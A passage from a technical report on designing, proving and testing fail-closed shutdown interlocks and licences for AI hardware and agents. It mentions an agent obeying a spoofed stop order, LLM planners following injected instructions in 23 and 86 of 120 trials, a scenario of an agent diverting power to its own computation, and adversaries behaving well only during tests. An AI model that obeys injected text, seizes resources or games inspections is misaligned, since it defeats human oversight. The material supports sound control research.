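| 3 of 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the total number of meters, as with licences that need several signatures. So with a fixed number of meters, any added protection against forced shutdowns reduces protection against false permits by the same amount. Requiring three permits from five meters would raise both numbers to three, provided the adversary can't reach several meters through one shared cable.

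An adversary may be able to block commands by delaying them, without cutting the connection. When D'Agati and colleagues made network delays longer than the commands' validity period, XAIR blocked legitimate commands, and they describe this as a denial-of-service mechanism. They recommend setting the period from measured delays, which helps with ordinary congestion but not against an adversary who can add as much delay as they like.

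Forged stop orders can also cause unwanted shutdowns. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. Orders sent over a network therefore need authentication.

The same precaution would be a mistake on a physical stop button, where a delay can kill. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its buttons for fear of pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. These are only a few cases, but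 they suggest that making a stop harder to misuse can also make people less likely to use it.

Perez proposes requiring authentication for remote orders and fitting physical equipment that an AI controls with a marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. For the rack, this would mean that anyone in the room could press a button beside the cabinet, while anyone elsewhere would have to send a signed message. A saboteur could still press the button, but would have to get into the building and could stop only one rack at a time.

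### How long should a chip licence last?

With chip licences, which let a chip do a fixed amount of work, the trade-off is measured in days. Suppose an owner keeps a reserve of seven days' work at full speed and tops it up daily. If the network fails just before a top-up, the chip can run for six more days. If the regulator decides to stop the chip just after a top-up, it can run for seven. To survive an outage of length D with a top-up every R, the owner needs

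reserve ≥ D + R

and a denial can take as long as the whole reserve. Each extra day of protection against outages delays the regulator's decision by another day.

The reserve also protects against forced shutdowns. An adversary would have to block the licences for at least six days, which gives the owner time to notice and find another route.

The licence design described earlier affects this choice partly because its allowance counts operations, so an owner can stretch it during an outage by slowing the chip. A licence that expired on a fixed date would not allow this.

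The messages are also small and can travel over any network, so a second connection may be better than a longer licence. If a satellite link kept every outage below four hours and the chip renewed its licence hourly, a five-hour licence would be enough.

Power cuts are harder to deal with, because the allowance resets to zero when the chip restarts. If a storm took out both the power and the network, even a seven-day reserve would be lost, and the chip would have to wait for the network to return. Keeping the allowance in permanent memory would solve this, but would give an adversary a stored value to tamper with.

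### Systems that are unsafe when stopped

Some systems become more dangerous when they stop abruptly. Perez explains that in a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and cutting the power can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before removing it.

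Other systems have no safe state within reach. Neither an aircraft in flight nor a ventilator supporting a patient can safely stop. Such systems need a fail-operational design, which keeps the essential function going after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance.

The usual method is redundancy. If two computers disagree, the system can detect the fault but can't identify which computer is wrong, so it can only stop. With three, it can follow the majority. But after one has failed, the remaining two can only detect the next fault. The method also assumes the computers fail independently. A programming error in all three gives a unanimous wrong answer, and an adversary who can write to two of them controls the vote.

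The Simplex architecture, which D'Agati and colleagues mention as related work, suits AI systems better. When an advanced controller behaves unacceptably, a decision module gives control to a simpler, verified one. This denies the AI control while the plant keeps running. The simpler controller needs its own sensors and its own path to the valves and motors, and the AI must not be able to write to any of them.

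The handover also has to start early enough. Suppose the simple controller can prevent a tank from overflowing only if it takes over by the time the tank is 90% full. If the level can rise by 1 percentage point a minute and the handover takes two minutes, the module must start the handover by 88%. With a limit of 90%, the level could reach 92% before the simple controller took over, which would be too late.

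### Keeping services running without the AI

The same problem can affect a whole country. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computation, and the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water stop working. Halting the agent doesn't restart them, and capacity returns only over several days.

Perez therefore proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum service running during an AI shutdown, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain the water supply. Each sector would have its own rules. The authority that can order a shutdown would also need a plan for working without the systems it may have to stop.

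Perez found no such duty in existing law. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close, since it lists switching to a backup or an earlier version among the measures the government should consider requiring. But an earlier version may be a poor fallback if a flaw in how the company trains its models caused the shutdown, since that version may have the same flaw.

A stop can also affect more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, so a hospital relying on it would have needed a substitute for nearly three weeks.

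These cases don't show that needless stops are the more common problem. Perez used two language models to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Among incidents involving physical harm or autonomous agents where a stop was possible but absent, most lacked the technical means to stop the system. But a database of AI harms is a poor place to look for needless stops, so the 80% figure can't show how they compare with failures to stop.

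### Stops that skip the checks

If a stop command had to pass the same checks as a start command, a broken sensor could keep a dangerous machine running. To avoid this, XAIR denies commands that increase activity, such as resuming a production line, when its information is stale or missing, but requires only a valid format for a stop. It doesn't check the stop's age or stated conditions, and a lost connection to the record of the factory's state can't block it. The operator decides in advance which types of action count as stops, so a planner can't get a restart through by labelling it a stop. Emergency stops use separate safety hardware and never pass through XAIR.

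A stop can still fail if a command sent before it takes effect after it. Suppose a planner sends "resume" and, while XAIR is checking it, an operator sends "stop". The line stops, and then the delayed "resume" starts it again. XAIR prevents this by recording the time of each stop and blocking every earlier command for the same target.

D'Agati and colleagues tested this rule by delaying the check on a resume command by 40 milliseconds and sending a stop 0 to 60 milliseconds after the command. They ran 330 trials in each of XAIR's two modes for releasing commands. Without the rule, the resume command went out after the stop in 238 trials in one mode and 245 in the other. With the rule, this never happened, and all 100 valid commands in each control group still went through.

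The rule can't recall a command that has already left XAIR, and it covers only commands that pass through the same copy of the software. It also relies on the time the sender writes into each command. XAIR is designed for senders that may be faulty but not malicious, and it doesn't authenticate them. An adversary who could write a later time into a command could get past the rule, and one who could send a well-formed stop could halt the line.

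*AuthGuard-R* has a separate policy for a robot's emergency actions. Unlike XAIR's stops, these actions have narrow conditions attached, which makes sense because some of them involve movement, such as returning to a marked safe position.

The published experiments tested ordinary commands but not the emergency policy. Two language models planned a robot's actions while false instructions reached them through untrusted channels, such as text seen by a camera. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the false instructions in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions, but seven are too few to show that false denials are rare. A system that wrongly rejected a quarter of legitimate actions could plausibly still accept all seven.

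One early run shows how an apparently safe action can go wrong. The robot was supposed to return to base only when a trusted sensor showed a low battery, but the mission's rules omitted this condition, so AuthGuard-R accepted an unjustified return. After the researchers added the condition, it rejected the same action. An attacker who can trigger a false return to base can end a delivery without causing any physical danger.

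### A default for each action

Like the door latch that bars entry but lets people out, the rack needs a separate default for each action. Applying the cost inequality might give these:

| Action | Default when a reading is missing or stale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the rack's power | Deny | The rack may overheat |
| Cut the rack's power | Permit | The loss is usually only an interrupted computation |
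| Start the cooling pump | Permit | Extra cooling does little harm |
| Stop the cooling pump | Deny until the rack's power is off | The rack may overheat within seconds |
| Unlock the cabinet | Deny | The contacts inside may be live |

Stopping the pump is a good test of the rule because it is both a stop and a hazard. If the rack draws 100 kW and holds 20 kilograms of water, then without the pump the water warms by about

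100/(4.2 × 20) ≈ 1.2 °C per second

and a safety margin of 30 °C lasts about 25 seconds. If an operator classified "stop the pump" as an ordinary stop, XAIR would let it through without checking anything, and would block any earlier command to restart the pump. D'Agati and colleagues warn that mistakes in either direction have a cost, since an unclassified stop has to pass all the checks and a restart classified as a stop avoids them.

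But the pump can't simply be impossible to stop, because a leak might spray water onto live equipment. The solution is a sequence:

1. Open the rack's contactor.
2. Measure the voltage to confirm that the rack is off.
3. Stop the pump.

The contactor opens in 0.05 seconds and the interlock never blocks it from opening, so the sequence adds almost no delay. The sequence fails if the contactor has welded shut, because the voltage then stays on and the pump keeps running, spraying water onto a live rack. Neither default is safe in that case, so the rack needs a second switch upstream of the contactor.

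The same issue arises with robots, and AuthGuard-R sensibly lists stopping and releasing force as different actions. A robot arm has to let go if it is pinning someone against a wall, but it must not let go if it is holding a heavy load above someone.

### Latching and reset

Cutting the rack's power is nearly always safe, but restoring it can be dangerous, so the interlock latches after a denial. The reset should only make a restart possible, and a separate command should close the contactor, so that pressing the reset button by mistake doesn't turn on the power.

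XAIR's stop blocks commands from before the stop, but it doesn't latch, so a planner can restart the line a second later with a new command if the other conditions hold. Operators can prevent this by attaching a condition that planners can't remove, such as the presence of a person, to every restart or reset.

A latch also matters after a danger has passed. In another experiment, D'Agati and colleagues paused a simulated production line and resumed it while an earlier command was still on its way. An interlock that checked only whether the line was running carried out 582 of 2,000 such commands, even though someone could have opened a guard and reached inside during the pause. Checking a version number that went up with every pause and restart blocked all of these commands. For the same reason, resetting the rack should discard every command that was waiting when the power went off.

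The record of a denial has to survive a restart. In the researchers' test program for an industrial controller, the version number resets to zero after a restart and repeats after about 327 seconds, so an old command's number could in principle match the current one by coincidence. The rack's controller avoids a similar problem if it always starts up in the denied state.

Latching makes every false denial more expensive. If false denials are 28 hours apart, as in the earlier calculation with three lost messages, and a technician takes half an hour to reset the rack each time, the rack loses

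0.5/28.5 ≈ 1.8%

of its running time. With messages lost in bursts, the same rule gave a false denial every 80 seconds, and the rack would be unusable.

An adversary who can drop messages could exploit an interlock that resets itself after a denial caused by a missing reading and requires a person only after an actual overload. They could hide an overload by blocking the readings first, so that the denial looked like a network fault, or switch the rack on and off until the contactor wore out. A safer rule would allow one automatic reset a day, and only if the meter's stored peak shows that the draw stayed within the limit throughout the gap. A person would have to reset the interlock after any further denial that day.

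Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found none that specifies who may authorize a system's return to service after an official stop, or on what evidence. In the Anthropic case, access returned in stages after the company trained a classifier to block the weakness the government had identified. Perez recommends that every emergency order state the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the company has met them. The order would also expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Expiry prevents a mistaken stop from lasting indefinitely, but unlike a latch, it may let the system restart even if nobody has fixed the fault.

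## How can anyone check that an interlock really fails closed?

The rack's interlock may go years without having to stop an overload. During that time, a working interlock and one that can no longer open the contactor look the same, because both leave the power on. Engineers use four kinds of evidence to tell them apart.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability arithmetic | How often wear is likely to leave the interlock unable to deny | Design mistakes and deliberate acts |
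| Fault injection | How the system responds to the faults that someone tried | All other faults |
| Formal proof | That no fault in a model of the system leads to a permit | Anything missing from the model |
| Testing in service | That this contactor opened today | Whatever changes afterwards |

### The probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the interlock has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* defines the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg, as the average probability that a safety function can't respond to a demand. It also equals the average share of time the function is out of action. The calculation below includes only failures that prevent a denial and that the system doesn't detect by itself.

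Suppose the rack has one channel, meaning one complete chain of meter, logic and contactor. Such hidden failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ an hour, and a technician tests the channel every τ = 8,760 hours, or once a year. The probability that the channel has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. This rises steadily from 0 to 0.00876 over the year, so its average is half the final value:

PFDavg = λτ/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

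That averages about 38 hours a year without protection, but the hours come in rare, long outages. A channel like this works for 114 years on average before it fails, and the failure then goes undetected for about six months, until the next test. A few years of passed tests on one rack are therefore weak evidence that λ is right. Someone with 1,000 racks would expect about nine failures a year and could use them to check λ.

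Now suppose the rack has two channels, either of which can deny. An overload gets through only if both have failed. If they fail independently, the probability of this at time t is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 170 times better than one channel. But a power surge might damage both meters, or a technician might set the same wrong scale on both. The usual method assigns a fraction β of all failures to such shared causes. With β = 5%:

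independent failures: (0.95 × 0.00876)²/3 ≈ 0.2 × 10⁻⁴

shared failures: 0.05 × 0.00876/2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

total: PFDavg ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

Shared failures make up about 90% of the total, and the second channel improves the interlock only 18 times.

Even a β of 5% may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggested β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. For pressure, level, temperature and flow sensors, they suggested 15%, which would raise the rack's PFDavg to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times the earlier figure. The number of shared failures varied greatly between installations, so a data centre would need its own records.

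The calculation also assumes that each channel has its own contactor. If both channels control a single contactor with a hidden failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, that contactor adds 4.4 × 10⁻³ and cancels nearly all the benefit of the second channel. Two contactors in series avoid this, because either one can cut the power.

Repairs also affect PFDavg. The formula from the main international standard for electronic safety systems, reproduced in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), includes repair times and failures that the system detects itself. In a two-channel example from Lundteigen and Rausand, the machine runs without protection during month-long repairs, which contribute 57 times as much to PFDavg as hidden failures do. Repairs contribute nothing if the rack stays off while they are done.

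### Why the average doesn't apply to an adversary

PFDavg treats the time of the overload as unrelated to the state of the interlock. With one channel, an accidental overload has a 0.44% chance of coming while the channel is out of action. An adversary who could tell when the channel had failed would simply wait. The relevant figure would then be the chance that the channel fails at any time while the rack is in service, which over ten years is

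1 − e^(−0.0876) ≈ 8.4%

and an overload during such a failure would succeed every time.

Even the 8.4% figure applies only if the adversary leaves the interlock alone. Someone who can write to a settings file shared by both channels can disable both at once, which in effect makes β 100%.

Software needs a different model even without an adversary. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes PFDavg as mainly a measure for hardware, and assigns on-demand software a constant probability of failure at each demand. The Therac-25's counter, which skipped a safety check on every 256th pass, roughly fits this model. A yearly test doesn't reduce this probability, because software doesn't wear out and the test restores nothing.

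### Faults injected into a chip design

Engineers also use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and observing the response. Xue writes in *Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the Presence of Soft Errors* that testing every fault in a complex design is practically impossible, and that testing randomly chosen faults reduces coverage. Engineers can still test every fault in a small, important part of a chip.

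lowRISC has helped to do this for the security chip OpenTitan before manufacture. Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *SYNFI*, describe a tool that works on the netlist, the list of logic gates that design software produces from a circuit description. The tool makes two copies of the part under test and changes one or more gates in one copy. A solver then looks for a case in which the altered copy gives a wrong output without raising an alarm.

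One target was the signal that releases the encryption unit's result when the calculation is finished. A false signal could release intermediate data, so it resembles a false permit on a data path. Nasahl and colleagues protected the signal with a three-bit code and three copies of the circuit that produces it.

| Circuit | Faults at once | Cases tried | False releases without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
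| Unprotected | 1 | 31 | 84% |
| Protected | 1 | 573 | 0 |
| Protected | 2 | 170,982 | 0 |
| Protected | 3 | 35,222,293 | 0.02% |

For the input values tested, an adversary could not defeat the interlock with any one or two faults of the modelled kinds. Roughly 7,000 combinations of three simultaneous faults would defeat it.

The tests also showed that design software had weakened a code, a risk described in OpenTitan's guidelines. The command to erase the flash memory uses the words 1001 and 0110, which differ in all four bits, so turning one into the other should take four faults. But in both words the outer two bits are equal, as are the inner two, so the software had replaced four registers with two, and two faults were enough. Marking the registers as "dont_touch" restored the code's original strength.

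A code can also be weaker than the number of differing bits suggests. OpenTitan counts certain changes of its operating state and refuses any more after 24. The stored values for 23 and 24 differ in three bits, but a single gate controlled all three, so one fault could stop the count from advancing. Nasahl and colleagues considered the attack impractical because it gives the attacker only one extra change. The same layout would be much more serious in an interlock's permit signal.

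These results come from a model of logic gates. The tool doesn't represent very short electrical disturbances within a clock step. Later design software may simplify the circuit again, so engineers have to repeat the analysis on the final netlist. lowRISC also uses a simulator that can run the same fault experiments as its laboratory tests on physical chips. lowRISC doesn't inject faults into its reprogrammable prototype chips because the results don't carry over reliably to the finished chip. Its partners also test finished chips, but lowRISC's account gives no detection rates for those tests.

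### Faults injected into an emergency stop

Wen and Tan (2026) tested a complete two-channel design in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*. The prototype, intended for autonomous vehicles, runs on two different processors in one chip. Each processor reads the stop button through its own contacts and decides independently whether to stop. Every 5 milliseconds, each sends the other a status message with a sequence number and a checksum.

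Wen and Tan disconnected one channel's two inputs one at a time, then used software commands to make that channel report itself unhealthy in two ways. The other channel detected all four faults and entered its error state. Reversing the roles gave equivalent results, so the prototype detected all eight faults.

Eight is a small number. If the faults were a random sample of those that occur in practice, the true share of missed faults could still be as high as 31%, since

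0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05

A tester would need to try about 300 random faults without a miss to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of faults would be missed. The eight faults were also not random, and most of the software commands in the thesis set the flag that a detector would normally set. That tests the response to a detected fault, but not whether the detector would detect a real one.

The thesis gives diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, as 96% for one channel and 93% for the other. These figures are averages of standard values for each type of check, not experimental results. Wen and Tan report detection within one monitoring cycle, but by design a disagreement between the channels has to last 30 milliseconds before either acts on it. A separate watchdog has a limit of 50 milliseconds. Both times are settings, and the thesis doesn't report measured times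 from a fault to a stop.

Nor could it measure a real stop, because the prototype controls indicator lamps instead of a switch. This matters because of how the prototype encodes its outputs. Each channel has one output for "stop requested" and another for "healthy":

| State | Stop requested | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 0 | 1 |
| Emergency stop | 1 | 1 |
| Error or starting up | 0 | 0 |

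A switch connected only to the "stop requested" output would keep the vehicle running after an internal error or a broken wire. A switch that permits movement only when the outputs are 0 and 1 would stop it in both cases. The pair of outputs can therefore fail closed, but only if the switch reads both.

The assessment of shared failures also depends on testing that hasn't been done. The machinery standard awards points for precautions against these failures and requires at least 65. Wen and Tan give their design 80, but 25 of those points are for protection against electromagnetic interference, and they haven't tested the protection. Without those points, the score would be 55, below the minimum.

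### Proving that a fault can't produce a permit

A formal proof covers every case in a model, not just a sample of them. A model of a very simple version of the rack's logic could have three yes-or-no conditions: the reading is in range, the reading is recent, and no earlier denial is still in force. These conditions have eight combinations, and a program can check that the seven with at least one "no" all lead to denial.

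A real controller has far too many states to list, so engineers write the rule as a formula:

for every possible state: fault → no permit

They then use a solver to search for a state with both a fault and a permit. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds for the whole model. Unlike a failure rate, this result also applies when an adversary chooses the fault, as long as the model includes that fault.

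A proof can succeed for the wrong reason, though. If an engineer models the meter's reading as a number from 0 to 100, an overload never happens in the model, so "every overload leads to denial" is true even if somebody has deleted the comparison with 100 kW. A controller that never permits anything would also pass.

To rule out an empty proof, the engineer can ask the solver for examples of an overload and a permit, both of which should exist. The engineer can also remove the comparison and confirm that the proof then fails. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that a software gate for AI agents fails closed, along with a check that the proof isn't empty.

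Time makes proofs harder, because a fault can sit unnoticed in a register for a million clock steps before it has any effect. Checking the first 100 steps wouldn't find it. Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues, in *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults*, avoid this limit with an argument that covers any number of steps. For a single fault, it works as follows:

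1. Divide the chip's registers into groups.
2. Assume that the fault has corrupted at most one group and that no alarm has sounded.
3. Prove that after one more step, either an alarm sounds or the damage is still confined to one group.
4. Prove that in any such state, the outputs are correct unless an alarm sounds.

Since step 3 applies again after every clock step, the fault can never spread silently, whatever program is running.

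OpenTitan's main processor has two cores that do the same work while a circuit compares their results. Tollec and colleagues proved that this arrangement detects any single flipped bit in either core or in the comparison circuit. They also found bit flips in the processor's register file, its small working memory, that triggered no alarm. In simulations, an adversary could use these to defeat a PIN check or attack an encryption program. The team designed a fix, proved that it works against single faults, and contributed it to OpenTitan.

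The proof covers only single faults, so it does not apply to an adversary who can cause two. Nasahl and colleagues had found that if one core already contains a flipped bit, a fault in the comparison circuit can hide it.

People can also forget to apply a proof. OpenTitan's *Security Countermeasure Verification Framework* includes proofs that an error in a protected counter always leads to a fatal alert, but someone has to attach the check to every counter on the chip. OpenTitan therefore builds a small test into the counter that fails if the check is missing.

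A proof could cover the rack controller's logic but not a welded contactor. If the formal model takes "the reading is recent" as an input, the proof doesn't cover the clock that determines it either. Those parts need physical tests.

### Tests on the running rack

A good test plan states both the fault and the expected response. One test in OpenTitan's *keymgr testplan*, which covers the part of the chip that manages secret keys, sets an input to all zeros or all ones. The tester then confirms that an error and an alert appear and that the output and working state haven't changed.

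The list below does the same for the rack, using the earlier figures of 0.5 seconds for the maximum reading age, 0.1 seconds between checks and 0.05 seconds for the contactor to open. Before each test that should open the contactor, the technician confirms that it is closed and the rack has power, because otherwise an interlock that always kept the contactor open would pass.

| Test | Expected result |
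|---|---|
| Unplug the meter's cable | Contactor opens within 0.65 seconds |
| Connect the cable's two wires to each other | Contactor opens within 0.65 seconds |
| Replace the meter with a test source at 11.8 mA (97.5 kW) | Contactor stays closed |
| Raise the test source to 12.2 mA (102.5 kW) | Contactor opens within 0.65 seconds |
| Freeze the reading at 80 kW | Contactor opens after 20 identical readings, or about 2.2 seconds |
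| Stop the controller's clock | The separate watchdog opens the contactor within its time limit |
| Halt the main program but leave its timer routine running | The same |
| Restore good readings without pressing reset | Contactor stays open |
| Hold the reset button down during a fault | Contactor stays open |
| Turn the bypass key and wait | The bypass ends when its timer runs out |
| Try to change the limit from the rack's own software | The limit stays the same |

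The technician should measure the voltage on the rack's side of the contactor, because the controller's record shows only what it commanded. A recorder connected to both the test signal and the rack's supply can measure the delay between the two. The test source's output also has to vary slightly, as a real meter's does, or the rule against frozen readings will open the contactor during the 11.8 mA test.

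None of these tests shows that the meter measures correctly. The technician can check this without a real overload by sending a temporary network limit of 50 kW and running the rack at 60 kW. The interlock should then deny permission based on a real meter reading.

If the rack has two channels, each needs its own test. Unplugging both meters at once would open the power circuit even if one channel had stopped working months earlier. Testing one channel alone means holding the other at "permit", which is a form of bypass, so someone should stay beside the rack and check afterwards that both channels are back in service. At Buncefield, a backup switch could pass its test and then remain disabled because of the position of its test lever.

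Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces a single channel's PFDavg from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly as good as two channels with yearly tests. This works only if the monthly test is thorough. Suppose it overlooks 10% of hidden failures, and these remain until the owner replaces the equipment after ten years. The average is then

0.9 × (3.65 × 10⁻⁴) + 0.1 × (10⁻⁶ × 87,600/2) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻³

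which is slightly worse than one complete test a year. Pressing the stop button every month might be such a test, because it doesn't involve the meter at all. A sensible schedule would combine short monthly tests with the full list once a year and after any change to the wiring or software.

An adversary on the rack could behave well during a test and misbehave afterwards, so technicians shouldn't tell the rack's software when a test will happen. OpenTitan's alert handler randomizes its pings for a similar reason. Even a surprise test can't rule out later tampering.

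Test equipment can also create a new way to write to the interlock. Wen and Tan's prototype accepts fault commands over a serial connection, and one of them clears every stored fault. These commands are convenient in a laboratory, but a finished product should leave them out or require physical access to use them. On the rack, the socket for the test source should be inside the locked box that holds the limit setting.

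### What evidence is there for AI hardware?

The fault-injection results and proofs above come from a security chip, a vehicle-stop prototype and a software gate. They show that the methods work and find real mistakes, but they can't establish the failure rate of an interlock on an AI chip.

Petrie's embedded off-switch is supported only by reliability calculations. These use assumed probabilities, which have the same weaknesses as the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). The flexHEG prototype provides evidence for a power sensor, but not for the part that blocks data or the enclosure that responds to tampering.

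Rahaman and colleagues used fault injection to test their AI chip monitor, but they put the faults into the neural network rather than the monitor. Their results are evidence that the monitor can detect a damaged network, but they don't show whether the monitor itself fails closed.

A useful test of OpenAI's Control Room, which is software, would be to disconnect it from the programs that run the models and measure how long each model keeps producing output. Because an automatic stop failed in September 2026, OpenAI should also test the whole path from the monitor's alert to the last word of output.

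An interlock on a rack's power supply would be the easiest to check, because it can use ordinary meters, relays and contactors that have failure records, and a technician can reach every wire. Inside a chip, nobody can unplug the connection between a security block and the circuit it controls. An inspector could still withhold licences from a sample of finished chips and confirm that each one stops when its allowance runs out. The inspector should choose the sample, because an owner who had disabled the off-switch in some chips would offer the others for testing.
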